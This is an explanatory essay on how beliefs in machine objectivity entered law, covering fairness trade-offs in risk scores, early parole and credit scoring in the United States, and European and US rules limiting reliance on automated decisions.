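# How beliefs about machine objectivity enter law and affect human oversight

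## What machine objectivity means and how a law can rely on it

Machine objectivity is the belief that a decision is neutral or reliable because a machine or a formula made it. The belief matters to law because software now contributes to many decisions about individual people, such as whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, how much tax a household owes, or whether a family gets a benefit. Lawmakers must decide how much weight a court or an official may give to the software's output and whether a person must check it. Lawmakers who think the software is neutral have less reason to require a check.

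An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, with or without a human taking part. It is solely automated when no person has a real influence on the outcome. Neither kind has to involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both programs that follow fixed rules and programs that learn from data.

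Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it. Some of that disagreement may be about the word "objective", which has several meanings.

### Four senses of objectivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes three senses of objectivity: faithfulness to facts, freedom from value judgements and freedom from personal bias. It helps to divide machine objectivity slightly further, into consistency, disinterest, accuracy and value-freedom.

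Consistency means that the machine treats like inputs alike. A parole formula gives the same score for the same answers, whoever fills in the form. Chatbots often fail this test because they can give different replies to the same question. Writing about scientific images, the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison called the underlying ideal "mechanical objectivity", in which invariable routine replaces individual will and discretion. They distinguished it from trained judgment, the skill of the expert. *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) applies their distinction to current disputes about algorithms in expert fields.

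Disinterest is the absence of a personal motive, such as a grudge against the claimant or the hope of a bribe. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports a finding by the researcher Li that people see algorithmic decisions as less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones, and so as more neutral. They are right that the program itself has no personal motives, but the company that sold it and the agency that set it up may have some.

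Accuracy is a match between output and fact, and somebody has to measure it for a given task and population. A system can be consistent without being accurate. For example, benefits software with the wrong income limit in its code applies that limit to every case.

The most ambitious claim is that the machine is value-free, meaning that it embodies no contestable choice about what matters. Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no private interests could not build such a machine. Data are always compatible with more than one conclusion, so a designer has to decide which errors count as serious and how much confidence is enough. In Johnson's example, 70% accuracy is enough for a program that recognises human shapes if it only switches on office lights, but the program would have to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car.

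A rule can be objective in one sense but not in another, even when no computer is involved. The Nixon administration tied US social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic rather than the result of party bargaining. This rule is consistent and disinterested. But the index assumes that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer, and the philosopher Julian Reiss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, regards that assumption as ethically charged.

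### Why consistency does not give value-freedom

An invented example shows the gap in numbers. A risk assessment tool is a formula that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The tool in this example simply flags the people it rates as likely to reoffend. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the tool flags 500 in A and 200 in B. In both groups, 60% of the people with a flag go on to reoffend, as do 20% of the people without one, so a flag means the same thing in both groups.

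| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, reoffends | 300 | 120 |
| Flag, does not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| No flag, reoffends | 100 | 160 |
| No flag, does not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

Someone in group A who will stay out of trouble is three times as likely to get a flag as the same sort of person in group B. There is no bug, and the tool need not know which group anyone belongs to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the arithmetic that forces the gap:

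FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. For group A, where p is 40%, the formula gives an FPR of 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.75, or 33%. For group B, where p is 28%, the FPR is 0.28/0.72 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.43, or 11%. If PPV is the same in both groups and p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same across the groups.

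Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions: a score means the same thing in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in each group, and so is the average score of people who do not. All three can be met only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the prediction is perfect.

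Suppose a legislature nevertheless requires a false positive rate of 11% in both groups. If the agency had only this score to go on, it would have to remove two-thirds of the flags in group A at random. That would clear 133 people who would not reoffend, but also 200 who would. Among people without a flag, 36% would then reoffend in A and 20% in B, so the score would no longer mean the same thing in the two groups. The tool cannot show which arrangement is fairer, because fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

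Not everyone thinks the gap is unfair. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that only one of the statistical tests might be a true requirement of fairness: that a score mean the same thing for every group. Its main example is an imagined algorithm for predicting coin flips that is plainly fair and could not be improved, yet violates all the other tests. If the argument succeeds, the gap between 33% and 11% may be a reason to look closer but does not amount to unfairness. But the argument is a moral one that others dispute, and adopting the score in law means taking a side in that dispute.

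Setting the cut-off for a flag involves another such choice. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone harmless. If r is that ratio, an official who wants the lowest total cost should flag everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + r). When r is 2.6, the cut-off is 28% and the flags in the example don't change. When r is 15, the cut-off is about 6%, and the official would flag all 2,000 people based on the same predictions.

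A developer can answer that the tool only reports a probability and leaves the value judgement to the judge. Johnson traces this defence to debates about science in the 1950s, along with the reply that anyone who puts forward a probability has already accepted that the estimate is good enough to use. Philosophers still disagree about that reply. Either way, the defence does not cover a tool that gives the judge the label "high risk", because someone has already decided which probabilities count as high.

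None of this is a reason to prefer human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result holds whether people or software assign the risk, so a judge who sorts defendants by instinct faces the same conflict without seeing the table. This conflict divided the two sides over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

### Four legal routes

A legislature or court can act on a belief in machine objectivity in four main ways. Suppose a benefits agency's program calculates that a claimant has received €900 too much.

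The court may presume that the computer's finding is correct. Under a presumption of correct operation, a court assumes that a computer worked properly unless there is evidence that it did not. The agency then does not have to prove that its program works, and the claimant has to produce evidence of a fault, usually without access to the code or the error logs.

A statute may instead waive human review when software has done the calculation. Without the waiver, an official would ordinarily have to read the file or sign the demand before the claimant owed anything.

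A deeming clause treats a computer's output as an official's own decision. Public law usually gives powers to office-holders, so without such a clause, a demand that no official made might have no legal force. The clause need not imply that the output is correct, and the claimant may keep every right of appeal. A deeming clause alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone trusted the computer.

The last way a law can rely on machine objectivity is through its definitions. A law can impose duties on a category of systems and define that category so that some systems are exempt. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a decision falls outside the article if a person has a real influence on the result. Such an exemption can rest on faith in the official at least as much as on faith in the software. *The Flaws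 of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes human oversight as central to efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms. It criticises the policies that require oversight for assuming, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

### Forms of human review

In human review, a person with the power to change the outcome examines the case. The timing matters greatly to the person concerned. In the benefits case, an official could check the €900 before the demand goes out. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential at this stage because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. Review after the decision takes effect may be an audit of a sample of cases, which can expose a faulty program but leaves most files unread.

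Review on request reaches only people who ask for it, and to ask they must know that software made the decision and have time to object. They often bear the consequences while they wait. EU law provides for this kind of review in several places. Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), cite the GDPR's right to human intervention and the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to involve "appropriately qualified staff" in handling complaints about removed content, though the removal itself can be automatic. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that a later review can always repair the damage.

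A person can be present without reviewing anything, so the law tests for meaningful human involvement, which means taking a real part in the decision rather than only approving the machine's output. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes 2018 EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for deceptive arrangements in which outsiders wrongly believe a human is deciding. An honest reviewer can also do little more than approve the output because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence.

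Regulators have therefore begun to describe the conditions under which human reviewers should work. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks whether operators can halt the whole system without reprisal, whether they have a maximum workload per shift and whether a second person independently checks decisions with legal effects. It accepts lighter arrangements where the risk is lower. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human reviewer is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States.

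### Evidence that the belief shaped a law

Lawmakers can reduce human review without believing that machines are objective, so the claim that they held this belief needs evidence. The best evidence is a reason stated in the drafting history, which consists of the proposals, explanatory papers, amendments and debates that led to the final text. For example, a minister might tell parliament that officials need not check a computer's results because it has no prejudices. That statement would directly link the belief to the reduced review, but the majority may have had other reasons for supporting the law.

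A law's wording is the next best guide, provided that its treatment of machines is compared with its treatment of people doing the same task. Suppose a statute lets a court accept a computer's calculation without proof but requires a clerk to testify to the same sum worked by hand. The wording favours the machine but does not by itself show why.

"Technology-neutral" drafting, by contrast, applies the same rule whatever the means, so it gives machines no advantage. For example, a statute may give an electronic record the same standing as a paper one, or require reasons for every refusal, whether a clerk or a program issued it. A neutral rule may still spare computers some scrutiny in practice, but that is evidence only of the rule's effect.

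A law's effect alone is the weakest evidence that it relies on machine objectivity, because human checking can fall for several other reasons. The obvious one is cost, which should leave traces such as savings estimates in the budget papers. Another is volume, since an agency or platform with millions of cases may be unable to hire enough staff to read them at any price it could pay. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues suggest that people may accept full automation for low-stakes, uncontroversial and rote matters, because efficiency then outweighs other concerns. They add that people may also want it for some very high-stakes allocations, such as lotteries, so that nobody judges who deserves what.

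Fixed rules are another explanation. A rule-bound decision is an official decision that involves no discretion once the facts are known. For example, if a statute sets a €40 fee for every applicant over 18, a reviewer has no discretion to exercise, though someone may still have entered the wrong date of birth.

Measured accuracy is the rival explanation that is hardest to distinguish from a belief in machine objectivity, because in both cases the drafters say that they trust the machine. Drafters who rely on measured accuracy can point to an error rate, preferably alongside that of the officials whom the system replaces, and they would have reason to restore the checks if the system tested badly. Those who believe in machine objectivity give as their reason that a computer did the work.

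The historian Theodore Porter, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that officials turn to numbers when they are too weak to defend their own judgement in public. On that account, an automatic rule may owe more to distrust of officials than to admiration for machines. Schwemer and Koivisto argue that EU technology law instead reflects distrust of machines, which it treats as unknowable, and too much trust in humans. As a result, the law may protect poor human practices and miss out on improvements that well-designed automation could bring.

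## 1928–1976: Statistical formulas gain official trust in parole and credit

American officials began scoring people with formulas decades before they had computers, starting with parole. Many Illinois prisoners served sentences with no fixed end, and a parole board decided when to release each man, based largely on its members' impressions of him. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess offered the board an early risk assessment tool.

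### Burgess's parole score

Burgess took the records of 1,000 men paroled from each of three Illinois prisons and grouped them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, work record and age at release. For each factor, he compared each group's rate of parole violation with the average for all the men. A man got one point for each factor on which his group had violated parole less often than average. For example, if 28% of all the men broke parole but only 20% of those with a steady job did, a steady job was worth one point.

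In Burgess's best-known table, 1.5% of the men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. But he calculated these rates on the same men whose records he had used to determine the points, so the table probably overstated how well the score would work on new prisoners. Critics objected almost immediately that every factor counted equally, however weakly it predicted violation.

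A clerk could add up the score without meeting the prisoner, but much of it was based on opinion. The factors included the trial judge's and prosecutor's views on leniency, a psychiatrist's prognosis and a "social type" such as hobo or gangster. They also included the nationality of the prisoner's father. The recorded outcome depended on other people too, since a man counted as a violator only if somebody caught him and reported it.

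Illinois continued to use the method. *Selection for Parole*, a Russell Sage Foundation monograph, contains a table of outcomes for 4,941 men paroled from the state's prisons between 1940 and 1945 and a form for recording results that staff had tabulated by machine.

### Did formulas beat the experts?

Burgess had shown that a formula could sort prisoners, but not that it did so better than the parole board. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with professionals in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 studies in which both had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or a return to prison. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

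Meehl asked how to combine information once someone has collected it. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* contrasts informal human judgement with a "formal, algorithmic, objective procedure" such as an equation. "Objective" describes only the step from the data to the prediction, so the data can still include a psychiatrist's opinion, as Burgess's did.

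In 2000 William Grove, Meehl and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, of 136 studies. *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of University of Minnesota lecture notes, reports that 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 found similar performance and 8 favoured the clinician. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Training and experience did not measurably help the clinicians. Interviews seem to have hurt their accuracy, since the formula's advantage was larger in studies where they had interviewed the person (an effect size of 0.2, against 0.07 without interviews). In the eight studies that favoured the clinicians, they generally had information that the formula lacked.

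The advantage of statistical formulas over human judgment varies by field. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas were rarely superior to doctors and usually reduced one kind of error, missed diagnoses or false alarms, while increasing the other. An agency therefore can't assume its formula is better than its staff without testing both.

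These comparisons do not settle whether the formulas are neutral. If the nationality of a prisoner's father helped to predict parole violation, including it would improve a formula's measured accuracy, but a legislature might well forbid its use. And if police watch one group more closely than another, a formula that accurately predicts arrests is partly predicting whom the police watch.

### The Salient Factor Score

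Federal parole authorities began testing a formula only in October 1972, when they were being criticised for how they used their discretion. In 1969 the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis had objected that the US Board of Parole decided cases without open standards or written reasons. The Board's pilot project led to explicit guidelines, written reasons and a right of appeal.

The guidelines were a grid, with the severity of the offence along one side and the prisoner's Salient Factor Score along the other, and each cell gave the usual range of time in prison. Hoffman and Beck (1974) described the score for the Board's research unit in *Parole Decision-Making*. A later version had seven items, including prior convictions, age at first commitment, history of opiate dependence and recent work or schooling. Totals ran from 0 to 11, and higher totals meant better prospects. The researchers built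 this version from the records of 2,497 prisoners released in 1970 and checked it on 2,149 others released in 1971 and 1972.

The score's stated purpose was equal treatment. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes it as part of an effort "to structure discretion and equalize decision making". The parole regulations, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut quoted in *Brach v. Nelson* (1979), likewise aimed for "a more consistent exercise of discretion" and fairer decisions. This emphasis on consistency suggests that the parole board wanted to do more than reduce reoffending.

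Officials used the score as a guide and could go outside the range if they explained why in writing. According to Hoffman (1994), breaking prison rules could delay release, and superior achievement in prison programmes could bring it forward. A 1981 article in the *Criminal Law Newsletter* complained that two people with the same offence and the same score could still leave prison months or even years apart. Courts could also check the paperwork. In *Brach*, the judge did not rule on the merits of the prisoner's claim because the notice explaining the parole decision was "fatally defective".

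### Credit scoring in the 1976 Act

Congress wrote a preference for statistics into consumer credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance.

Age was the difficult category because it predicts repayment. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), a White House file, contains the drafting history, including the committee reports. Figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward, printed by the House committee, showed that accounts two to eight months overdue made up 7.95% of the money owed by customers aged 18 to 24, but 1.63% of the money owed by those aged 65 and over. Yet many lenders refused or cut off older customers, often at about 65. The House bill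 would have let lenders consider age in judging creditworthiness only if it favoured the applicant.

The Senate committee added an exception for credit scoring, in which a lender gives points for an applicant's characteristics based on how earlier customers repaid. Lenders had testified that a typical system used eight to twelve characteristics and that age was among the best predictors. At one large retailer, 10.23% of the balances of the lowest-scoring customers were two to eight months overdue, compared with 2.02% for the highest-scoring. A majority of the committee concluded that a carefully constructed scoring system was "more fair and less discriminatory" than one that relied heavily on the subjective impressions of a lender's staff. Some members objected that scoring judged each applicant by the record of similar people who had applied before.

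The majority's statement is direct evidence that a belief about the fairness of formulas helped shape a law. The evidence that formulas were fair was weaker. The retailer's figures showed that its score ranked customers well, but the committee gave no comparable figures for loan officers and no measurement of discrimination under either method. The committee noted that the hearings had produced no serious complaints about lenders that used scoring. But it found that lenders rarely explained a refusal, so few applicants could have known that a score was the cause.

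House and Senate negotiators narrowed the exception by removing public assistance income from the characteristics that a system could score and by protecting elderly applicants. The House approved the compromise 384 to 3, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 677*. The U.S. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) allows a lender to use an "empirically derived credit system which considers age" if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound" under Federal Reserve rules. The system may not give an elderly applicant's age "a negative factor or value".

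### What counted as a sound formula

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to turn those phrases into rules in its Regulation B. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976) contains a first version of the rules, with explanations. Under this version, a lender would have to base its points on its own past applicants, or on those of a similar lender if it had too few. It would have to draw any sample by accepted statistical methods, test the system on applicants whose records were not used to build it, and repeat the test at suitable intervals. The lender could still set the pass mark as a business decision.

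The draft treated every other method as a "judgmental system", including unvalidated points systems. The Senate committee had taken the same view of scores that merely recorded a consensus among loan officers. The final regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, defines a scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", but the system must still meet the statistical tests before it can score age.

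The resulting rules on age can be put in a small table.

| May a lender... | Loan officer or unvalidated score | Validated score |
|---|---|---|
| count youth itself against a 22-year-old? | No | Yes |
| count old age itself against a 70-year-old? | No | No |
| count old age in a 70-year-old's favour? | Yes | Yes |

A loan officer may still ask about age to judge something else, such as how soon an applicant's salary will stop. In the Senate committee's example, an elderly person might not qualify for a condominium loan with a 5% deposit and a term longer than their life expectancy, but should qualify for a $10,000 home improvement loan secured on a $50,000 property. A validated scoring system may deduct points from a 22-year-old because young people default more often, but a loan officer may not turn the applicant down for that reason.

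The final regulation counts people as elderly from the age of 62. The Federal Reserve's draft gave an example of their protection. If a system gave the most points to applicants in their sixties, a 70-year-old had to get at least as many. Montgomery Ward wrote off 1.11% of balances each year for customers aged 65 and over, compared with 0.87% for those aged 55 to 64. A formula fitted to those losses alone might have given the older group fewer points, which the Act forbade.

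Congress barred scoring systems from using race or sex, regardless of their predictive value. The Federal Reserve had received evidence that some lenders could build separate scoring systems for men and women if they could ask applicants their sex. Separate systems would have substantially increased credit for women without reducing it for men. Leaving a characteristic out of a formula can therefore disadvantage the people the omission is meant to protect.

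The privilege for scoring was small. BankersOnline's *Validating a Credit Scoring System* (2001) described permission to score age as the "single benefit" of meeting the standard. The Act did not require anyone to use a formula, and it gave rejected applicants a right to specific reasons whether a person or a score had rejected them. It also did not settle the argument about fairness. A later Federal Reserve report to Congress recorded both the view that automation leaves less room for bias and the view that scoring may disadvantage minorities.

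### Distrust of judgement or better prediction

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers when they cannot defend their own judgement. His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit calculations stricter as railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its dams. Experts with more secure reputations could resist this pressure. In the 1850s, British actuaries, whose trade was calculation, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed rule could replace their judgement about whether an insurance company was sound.

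Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe a similar distrust within science, where experts distrusted themselves. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) opens with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical. His photographs from the 1890s showed that the splashes were irregular, and he realised he had been tidying them up. In Daston and Galison's account, such worries drew scientists to mechanical objectivity and so to images made by instruments. A photograph might be blurrier and less useful than a good drawing, but it was harder to accuse its maker of wishful thinking. During the 20th century, many scientists returned to trained judgement because raw images needed an expert to interpret them.

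Under both accounts, people could prefer a formula even when it is no more accurate. The simpler explanation is that officials and lenders chose formulas because the formulas predicted better. This explanation fits lenders best, because they lose money both on bad loans and on good customers they turn away, and large lenders were already using scoring before Congress rewarded it.

The simpler explanation fits the parole authorities less well. Burgess's method had been available since 1928 and Meehl's review since 1954, yet the federal Board acted only after critics had attacked its discretion. Porter's argument explains both the timing and the official emphasis on consistency. The Board still cared about accuracy, however, and tested its score on new groups of prisoners. A lack of suitable records may also explain some of the delay.

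Congress had both motives. Legislators demanded validation, which shows that they cared whether a formula predicted repayment. The claim that scoring was fairer rested on distrust of loan officers' impressions, though nobody had measured how much discrimination those impressions caused. But legislators also forbade some accurate predictions, so they did not think that a formula was value-free.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a researcher's online notebook, argues that even if risk formulas are no fairer or more accurate than judges' decisions, they are "more explicit and public", so voters can control them and researchers can improve them. This argument holds for the Salient Factor Score, because parole authorities published its items and points. It is weaker for credit scores, because lenders generally kept their formulas secret. The 1976 Act preserved the right to obtain a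 lender's standards through legal discovery, but only someone involved in a case could use that right.

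## 1978–1995: European and US law guards against deference to computers

In 1976, the year Congress accommodated credit scoring, the French government proposed a law to stop courts and officials from judging people by computer alone. The proposal grew out of a 1974 scandal over SAFARI, a project to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifying number. After press reports on the project caused an outcry, the prime minister barred new links between files without his permission and the government set up an inquiry.

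That inquiry, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), looked for specific cases where computers had harmed civil liberties and found few. Private agencies were already telling employers which workers to distrust, for example, but they still kept their files by hand. The inquiry wanted safeguards anyway, because much larger systems were on the way and most safeguards would take time to work. One section of its report is titled "Being able to dispute the 'truths' that come out of computers" (in translation; the quotation marks around "truths" are in the French).

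### The French law of 1978

Article 2 of the government's bill barred courts and administrative bodies from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved appraising human conduct. Parliament extended the rule to private bodies, such as employers and banks, but narrowed it to processing that describes a person's profile or personality. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, reprints the bill's article and the version that became law in January 1978.

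Parliament removed the word "sole" from the rule for courts. A French company could use a computerised personality profile as one consideration among several, but a judge could not base a decision on it at all. The stricter wording for judges already appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the text the upper house passed on 17 November.

Section 3 of the law gave people a right to know and dispute "the data and logic used in automatic processing" when someone relied on the results against them. The translation is from *Minding the machine* (Bygrave 2000), the most detailed early analysis of the European rules that followed.

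In a 1977 report for a French Senate committee, Jacques Thyraud gave reasons for the restrictions. According to Djeffal, Thyraud referred to "crime coefficients" in the United States, which could describe the parole scores of the time. He warned that decisions could lose their "humane character" and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone had to interpret the law. He also acknowledged that human decisions were fallible.

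These stated reasons show that worry about deference helped shape the law. The report warned that a judge or official with a computer's answer would stop taking responsibility for the decision. It did not argue that computers made more mistakes than judges.

### The Commission's proposals of 1990 and 1992

Few countries copied France's rule at first. Neither the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention nor the early German laws mentioned automated decisions. By Bygrave's count, fewer than a handful of countries had such a rule before 1995, among them Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992).

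The European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive, a law that tells member states what their national laws must achieve. The proposal, worded much like the French law, would give people the right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct and was based solely on an automated profile. The Commission reasoned that powerful institutions held extensive data about individuals, and that if they decided on the basis of a person's "data shadow" alone, the person would lose any chance to influence the outcome.

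In March 1992 the European Parliament asked for exceptions where the person had consented or there was a contract. It also wanted a right to challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. The Commission refused to accept consent as sufficient, because a job-seeker, for example, is in no position to bargain with an employer. It allowed automated decisions connected with a contract if the person got what they had asked for or had other safeguards.

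The Commission added a reason for the rule in its amended proposal. It warned that the result produced by increasingly sophisticated software "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

This is a direct statement that a belief in machine objectivity is dangerous, and the Commission made it to justify a legal restriction. Bygrave traces the passage to page 26 of COM(92) 422 final, dated 15 October 1992. The "data shadow" passage is older and comes from page 29 of COM(90) 314 final, the first proposal. (Djeffal's main text assigns it to the second draft, but his footnote gives the 1990 document.)

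The Commission wrote that misuse of data processing in decisions "may become a major problem in future". Djeffal takes this as an admission that it was not yet a problem. Like the French inquiry, the Commission acted on a prediction, and it gave no example of an official who had deferred to a computer.

The final directive of 1995 contained the rule as Article 15. The table shows how the wording changed.

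| Text | Decisions covered | What the text restricted |
|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court and administrative decisions appraising conduct | Automated processing as the sole basis |
| French law, 1978: courts | Court decisions appraising conduct | Any reliance on an automated profile |
| French law, 1978: others | Administrative and private decisions appraising conduct | An automated profile as the sole basis |
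| Commission, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions assessing conduct | An automated profile as the sole basis |
| Commission, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that adversely affect a person | An automated profile as the sole basis |
| Directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal or other significant effects | Automated evaluation of personal aspects as the sole basis |

### Article 15's four conditions

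Article 15 told member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It did not itself prohibit them. Bygrave notes that a country could let such decisions go ahead unless the person objected, as Norway did, or ban them with exceptions, as Belgium did. Either way, the right applied only if four conditions were all met:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision has legal effects for that person or significantly affects them.
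3. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
4. The purpose of the processing is to evaluate certain personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

Bygrave reads the word "decision" broadly. Something called advice or a plan can still fall under the article if whoever made it is likely to act on it. Software can also make a decision with no person present, for instance when a website changes its advertisements to suit a visitor's browsing history. Even if deciding is a mental act, Bygrave thinks the program's logic is close enough to one. If it isn't, the person responsible for the programming can count as the decision-maker.

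A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties. The test of a significant effect is vaguer. The 1992 draft covered only decisions that "adversely" affected a person, and although the final text dropped that word, Bygrave doubts that the article covers purely beneficial decisions. Being judged by a machine may sometimes insult a person's dignity enough to count, even without financial harm. A decision may also count if it leaves everyone's situation unchanged, as when an employer uses automated psychological tests and offers none of the applicants a job. The Commission thought that sending a brochure to people a computer had picked was too trivial to count, but Bygrave argues that charging some website visitors more than others could qualify.

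The fourth condition excludes many routine calculations. A cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty has not evaluated anyone's character, whereas a program that refuses a loan after analysing the applicant's payment history has. A program that decides pension eligibility from a person's income and assets is a harder case. Bygrave sees solid grounds for including such decisions because those figures, though they seem to reveal little about character, together form a rudimentary profile and indicate creditworthiness. The answer matters because governments automated such decisions early.

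Even when all four conditions were met, there were exceptions. A law could authorise the decision if it also protected the person's interests. An automated decision was also allowed in connection with a contract if it granted the person's request or if there were safeguards, such as a chance for the person to put their point of view. Bygrave objects that getting what one asked for can still be harmful. For example, a bank's program may approve a loan on worse terms than the applicant would have received if the program had considered their full circumstances. The applicant may be pleased and never learn of the error.

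Bygrave compares the right to "a house of cards", because it fails if any one of its conditions is not met. Even when someone used it successfully, the organisation only had to review critically the criteria behind the decision, and did not have to change them.

A companion right in Article 12 may have had more practical effect. It entitled people to know the logic behind such decisions, so organisations had to understand that logic well enough to explain it. Bygrave concludes that organisations had to document at least which categories of data their programs used and what part each category played.

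### The problem with "solely"

In 1992 the Commission warned about human decision-makers trusting computers too much. But the third condition limited Article 15 to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the article did not apply if a person took a real part in the decision, however much that person deferred to the machine.

The Commission seems to have expected the word "solely" to cover some of this deference. Its explanation described the forbidden conduct as "strict application by the user" of the system's results, which assumes there is a user. In its example, an employer would break the rule by rejecting an applicant solely on the result of a computerised psychological test. The Commission also described a new paragraph under which more dangerous decisions would require a larger share of human judgement. But the text of the article did not include this requirement, only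 the exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

Taken literally, "solely" would cover no decisions, because people write the programs. Bygrave closes part of the gap by proposing that a decision is solely automated if no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome. Under this reading, someone has to actively assess the computer's result before it becomes the decision, so a manager's signature alone is not enough.

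Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing a loan, but the applicant's file shows that she has just paid off her debts. One loan officer signs the refusal without opening the file. On Bygrave's reading, this is still a solely automated decision and Article 15 applies. Another officer reads the file, notices the repayments, and refuses the loan anyway, assuming the program must be right. Because this officer assessed the result, the refusal probably falls outside the article, even though the Commission had warned about this kind of deference. An officer who always defers to the computer arguably has no real influence on the outcome, but the applicant would have trouble proving how the officer reached the decision, since she gets the same letter either way.

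Of the texts in the table, the French rule for courts best addresses the worry about deference, because a judge who may not rely on a profile at all has nothing to defer to. But the judge also cannot use an accurate profile. A ban on giving a computer's result "too much" weight would avoid that loss, but courts would have to decide how much is too much. A ban on relying "solely" on the result is easier to apply, which may be why the word remains in Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced Article 15 in 2018.

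### Verification before benefit cuts in the United States

The US Congress dealt with a different use of computers in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. In computer matching, an agency compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both or whose details conflict. It might compare a list of benefit claimants with a payroll to find claimants who have not reported their wages.

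Under the Act, an agency could not cut, suspend or issue a final denial of a federal benefit because of a match until it had independently verified the information. The agency had to investigate facts such as the amount of any income or asset, whether the person could actually use it, and when. It also had to tell the person what it had found and give them time to contest it.

Suppose a match finds $6,000 in a bank account under a claimant's name, but the money belongs to the claimant's elderly mother, who added her child's name so that someone could pay her bills. The bank's record and the comparison are both correct, but the conclusion that the claimant has $6,000 to spend is wrong. An official who cut the benefit without checking would break the 1988 Act, however carefully they had read the computer's report. That official's involvement could rule out a challenge under Article 15. Even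 a fully automatic cut might fall outside the article, because it is unclear whether a bank balance is a "personal aspect".

The American rule thus dealt with deference more directly than the European one. It applied to any adverse action that resulted from a match and specified what the official had to find out. It was also stricter about machines than about people, since it covered computerised comparisons but not a clerk's comparison of two paper lists. In other respects it was much narrower. It did not restrict private lenders or employers, and it would be hard to extend to predictions, because an official can find out whose money is in an account but cannot verify today that a borrower will default next year.

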